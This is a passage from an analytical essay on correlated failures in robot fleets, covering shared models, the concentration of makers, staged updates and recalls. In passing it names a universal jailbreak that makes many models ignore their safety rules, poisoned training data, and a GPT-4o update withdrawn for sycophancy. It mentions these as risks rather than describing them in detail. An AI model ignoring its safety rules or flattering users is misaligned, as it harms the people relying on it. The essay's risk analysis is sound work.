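The two parts of the bracket are equal when n is about 1/ρ, which is 1,000 robots here. So the fourth premise, stated more exactly, is that small numbers keep correlation from mattering only while n is well below 1/ρ. A hypothetical population of 4,300 would be past that point if ρ were 0.001 but not if it were 0.00001, and we can't tell which is closer from the success rates that robot developers publish. An insurer that counts failures by the year would reach that point with fewer robots, because a persistent defect produces a higher correlation over a year than over a day.

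### Ten kinds of hardware

The sceptic can answer that nobody will deploy 10,000 identical robots. Suppose the 10,000 belong to ten hardware families of 1,000 each, and failures are correlated only within a family. Each robot's failures are then correlated with those of 999 others instead of 9,999, and the bracket falls from 11 to 2. This is a good reply because the sceptic can concede that the robots share a model, and that robots of the same make fail together slightly more often than chance predicts, and still remove nine-tenths of the extra variance.

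But this assumes that the correlation between families is zero. If it is even 0.0002, a fifth of the correlation within a family, the bracket rises to 3.8. There are nine times as many robots outside each family as inside it, so the weaker correlations add 1.8 in total, while the stronger ones add 1.

| 10,000 robots, averaging 10 failures a day | Bracket | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 3.2 |
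| Ten families, linked only within each family | 2 | 4.5 |
| Every robot different, weak links between all | 3 | 5.5 |
| Ten families, with weak links between them | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| One family | 11 | 10.5 |

Splitting the robots into more families removes only the links within families. Even if all 10,000 robots had different bodies, the weak links between them would keep the bracket at 3. With a million robots in ten families, links within families would add 100 to the bracket and links between families would add 180. Hardware variety would still be worth having, because it would lower the bracket from 1,001 to 281, but most of the 281 would come from whatever the families had in common, such as a tendency to misjudge the same dangers.

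### What variety can't average out

Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this result for software agents that share a foundation model. In their setting, each agent suffers harm of its own, independently of the others, and occasionally a common shock adds to everyone's harm. Applied to robots, let q be the chance of a shock on a given day, M the average extra harm per robot when it comes, and μ the average harm from local causes. Over the worst fraction α of days, the average harm per robot in a very large population approaches

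Mq/α + μ,

as long as shocks are no more common than those worst days. The number of robots doesn't appear in the formula. Local harm has averaged out to μ, but the shock has not.

In the earlier fleet with a shared trigger, a shock causes half the robots to fail on one day in 1,000, while one robot in 2,000 fails on an ordinary day. Over the worst 1% of days, an average of about 5% of the robots fail, which is about 50 a day in a fleet of 1,000 and 50,000 a day in a fleet of a million. Without the shock, the average over the worst 1% of days in a very large fleet would be close to the ordinary one in 2,000.

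The theorem allows the shock to affect some agents more than others, and only the average effect matters in the end. A robot sturdy enough to withstand the shock helps by lowering M, but mixing sturdy and fragile robots has no further benefit. The sceptic's ten families do better when each has its own shocks, because those shocks average out as the number of families grows.

A second theorem by Nagaraj and Lee shows that the harm from a shock that can't be undone depends on the product g(1 − c), where g is the fraction of agents that the shock can affect and c is the fraction of the extra harm that safeguards prevent. Fitting every robot with a stop that prevents 80% of the extra harm would therefore do as much as moving 80% of the robots to a model without the weakness. In the example, either would cut the 5% to about 1%. The first option is a form of the sceptic's first premise, provided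 that the stops don't rely on the shared model. Detecting the harmful act afterwards makes no difference in this theorem, because the harm can't be undone. To apply these results to robots, someone still has to measure q, M and g.

Buying models from several suppliers lowers g for a flaw in one model, but some weaknesses affect the whole technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of a universal jailbreak, an input that makes many different models ignore their safety rules. Other examples are poisoned data that reaches every developer's training set and a flaw in a communication standard that almost all agents use. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. A court ruling that expands liability would also raise the cost of accidents for many companies at once, even if the accidents were independent.

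Insurers of software agents mostly respond to these risks by excluding some, such as large outages at a model provider, and by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The paper argues that they should instead map their exposure. It cites an estimate that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, but says nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers. An insurer of robots would also need to know how many of them depend on the same providers' models.

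### What a clean record shows

An operator's robots can work for a year without any cluster of failures even if they share a trigger that could cause one. A shared trigger with a daily chance of 1 in 1,000, like the one in the earlier example, has a 69% chance of not occurring in a year. The operator would have to wait about eight years to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

More robots don't shorten the wait, because 10,000 robots go through the same 365 days as ten robots do. They do provide much better evidence about local failures. If 10,000 robots run for a year, or 3.65 million robot-days, without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of a local failure is below about 1 in 1.2 million per robot per day. From the same year, the operator can rule out with 95% confidence only shared triggers that occur more often than about once every 120 days.

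A small pilot can also miss a defect that is triggered by local conditions. Suppose a model always misjudges a certain scene, which each robot meets on one day in 100,000. A pilot of 100 robots has a 69% chance of running for a year without meeting it. If the operator then expands to 10,000 robots, the fleet will meet it about 37 times a year. A flaw that the pilot was likely to miss now causes an accident about every ten days, even though neither the model nor the sites have become more dangerous.

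Humanoids have especially short records. According to IDC, more of them shipped in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so most of those shipped since the start of 2025 had been at work for less than six months by the end of June. Many also do unusual work. Counterpoint attributes 33.6% of shipments to entertainment, 27% to research and the production of training data, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, as reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts shows and guided tours as commercial. Even a long record of dancing safely at trade fairs provides almost no evidence about how safely a humanoid would handle hot kettles or move around toddlers.

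Frequent updates shorten the record further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls rapid patching an underappreciated benefit, because a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses when developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. But each new model may have new flaws. If a robot maker replaces its model every six months, no version will be in service for the eight years the operator would have to wait.

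### More makers, but not always more variety

Whether the sceptic's ten families are realistic depends on which robots people buy, and two companies currently dominate the market. According to Counterpoint, AGIBOT shipped 43% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree 31%, while the next three makers shipped 3% to 5% each. At those shares, two humanoids picked at random would come from the same maker about 29% of the time, compared with 10% for ten equal families. If each maker is one family and the correlations are as before, the bracket for 10,000 robots is 3.9 with no links between families and 5.3 with the weak links. Grouping robots by maker may overstate how alike they are, though, since AGIBOT sells both legged and wheeled machines.

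There is little sign of change so far. In Omdia's early count for 2025, the same two companies shipped about 72% of humanoids. Fortune (2026) reports a later version of the count, in which each company shipped more than 5,000 of just over 13,000 humanoids.

Makers have a reason to standardise because deploying many robots with the same body makes it easier to train a large model for that body, as Domae and colleagues point out. A popular robot produces data that can be used to improve it, which helps sell more units. Unitree's G1 is the most widely shipped humanoid, with about 7,000 units. Robots from different brands may also be more alike than they seem if their makers buy cameras, motors or computing modules from the same suppliers. Two brands with the same camera in the same place would give the shared model much the same view of a glass shelf.

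Other trends make robots' bodies and workplaces more varied. The International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming and cheaper installation to bring robots to new uses and customer groups. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and data collection within five years. A robot that cleans hotel rooms needs different hands from one that loads trucks, and will meet different situations.

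But hardware can become more varied while models become less varied. A new maker has little data, so it has good reason to start from a model someone else has trained. Domae and colleagues add that common interfaces make it easier to pool data even when bodies differ. A hundred new brands could then bring a hundred new bodies and more robots running the same few models. This would strengthen the first premise and weaken the fourth.

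### Updates and recalls

One clear advantage of a large fleet is that a developer can try an update on a few robots first. Suppose a bad update raises each robot's chance of failing from 0.001 to 0.01 a day. If the developer gives it to all 10,000 robots for a week, about 700 failures follow instead of the usual 70. If the developer gives it to only 1% of them, those 100 robots have about seven failures in the week, when fewer than one would be normal. By stopping the release after four failures, the developer would catch the bad update 92% of the time and stop a good one less than 1% of the time.

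In a fleet of 100, the same 1% is a single robot, which has a 93% chance of completing the week without a failure. Staged updates therefore protect large fleets better than small ones. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, the developer keeps g at 1% until the update has some operating record.

Staging works poorly for flaws that need a rare trigger. A trigger with a daily chance of 1 in 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of occurring during a one-week trial. A trial can also miss flaws with more common triggers. Waymo's school-bus defect led to a citation about every four days across a fleet of some 3,000 cars. At that rate, a trial on 1% of the cars would have led to a citation about every 400 days.

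Staging also needs someone to run it. Google can release a new version of an online model to a few robots at a time and compare their records with those of the other robots. If 300 companies have downloaded a model and each updates it when it likes, their robots will run a mix of old and new versions. That limits g for a while, but there may be no one comparing the results.

Quick recalls limit the harm from flaws that get through. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update within about a week in 2025, after many users found that it had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Robots usually need more checks before a change, but an operator can restrict what they do in the meantime, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into a flood.

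The table shows how recalls depend on fleet size if a shared defect causes one accident per 100,000 robot-days, investigators recognise it after three accidents appear in pooled records, and a correction then takes 30 days to reach every robot.

| Robots | Time until the third accident | Further accidents before the correction is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 years | almost none |
| 10,000 | 30 days | 3 at most |
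| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 300 at most |

Three accidents are enough to reveal the defect in a fleet of any size, and a larger fleet reaches three sooner. But the number of accidents that happen while the defect is being corrected grows in proportion to the number of robots. The figures also assume that accidents happen one at a time, rather than all at once from a shared trigger.

With a million robots, then, correcting the defect quickly matters far more than discovering it quickly. Discovering it after one accident instead of three would prevent two accidents. Restricting every robot within a day, instead of correcting them over 30 days, would prevent as many as 290.
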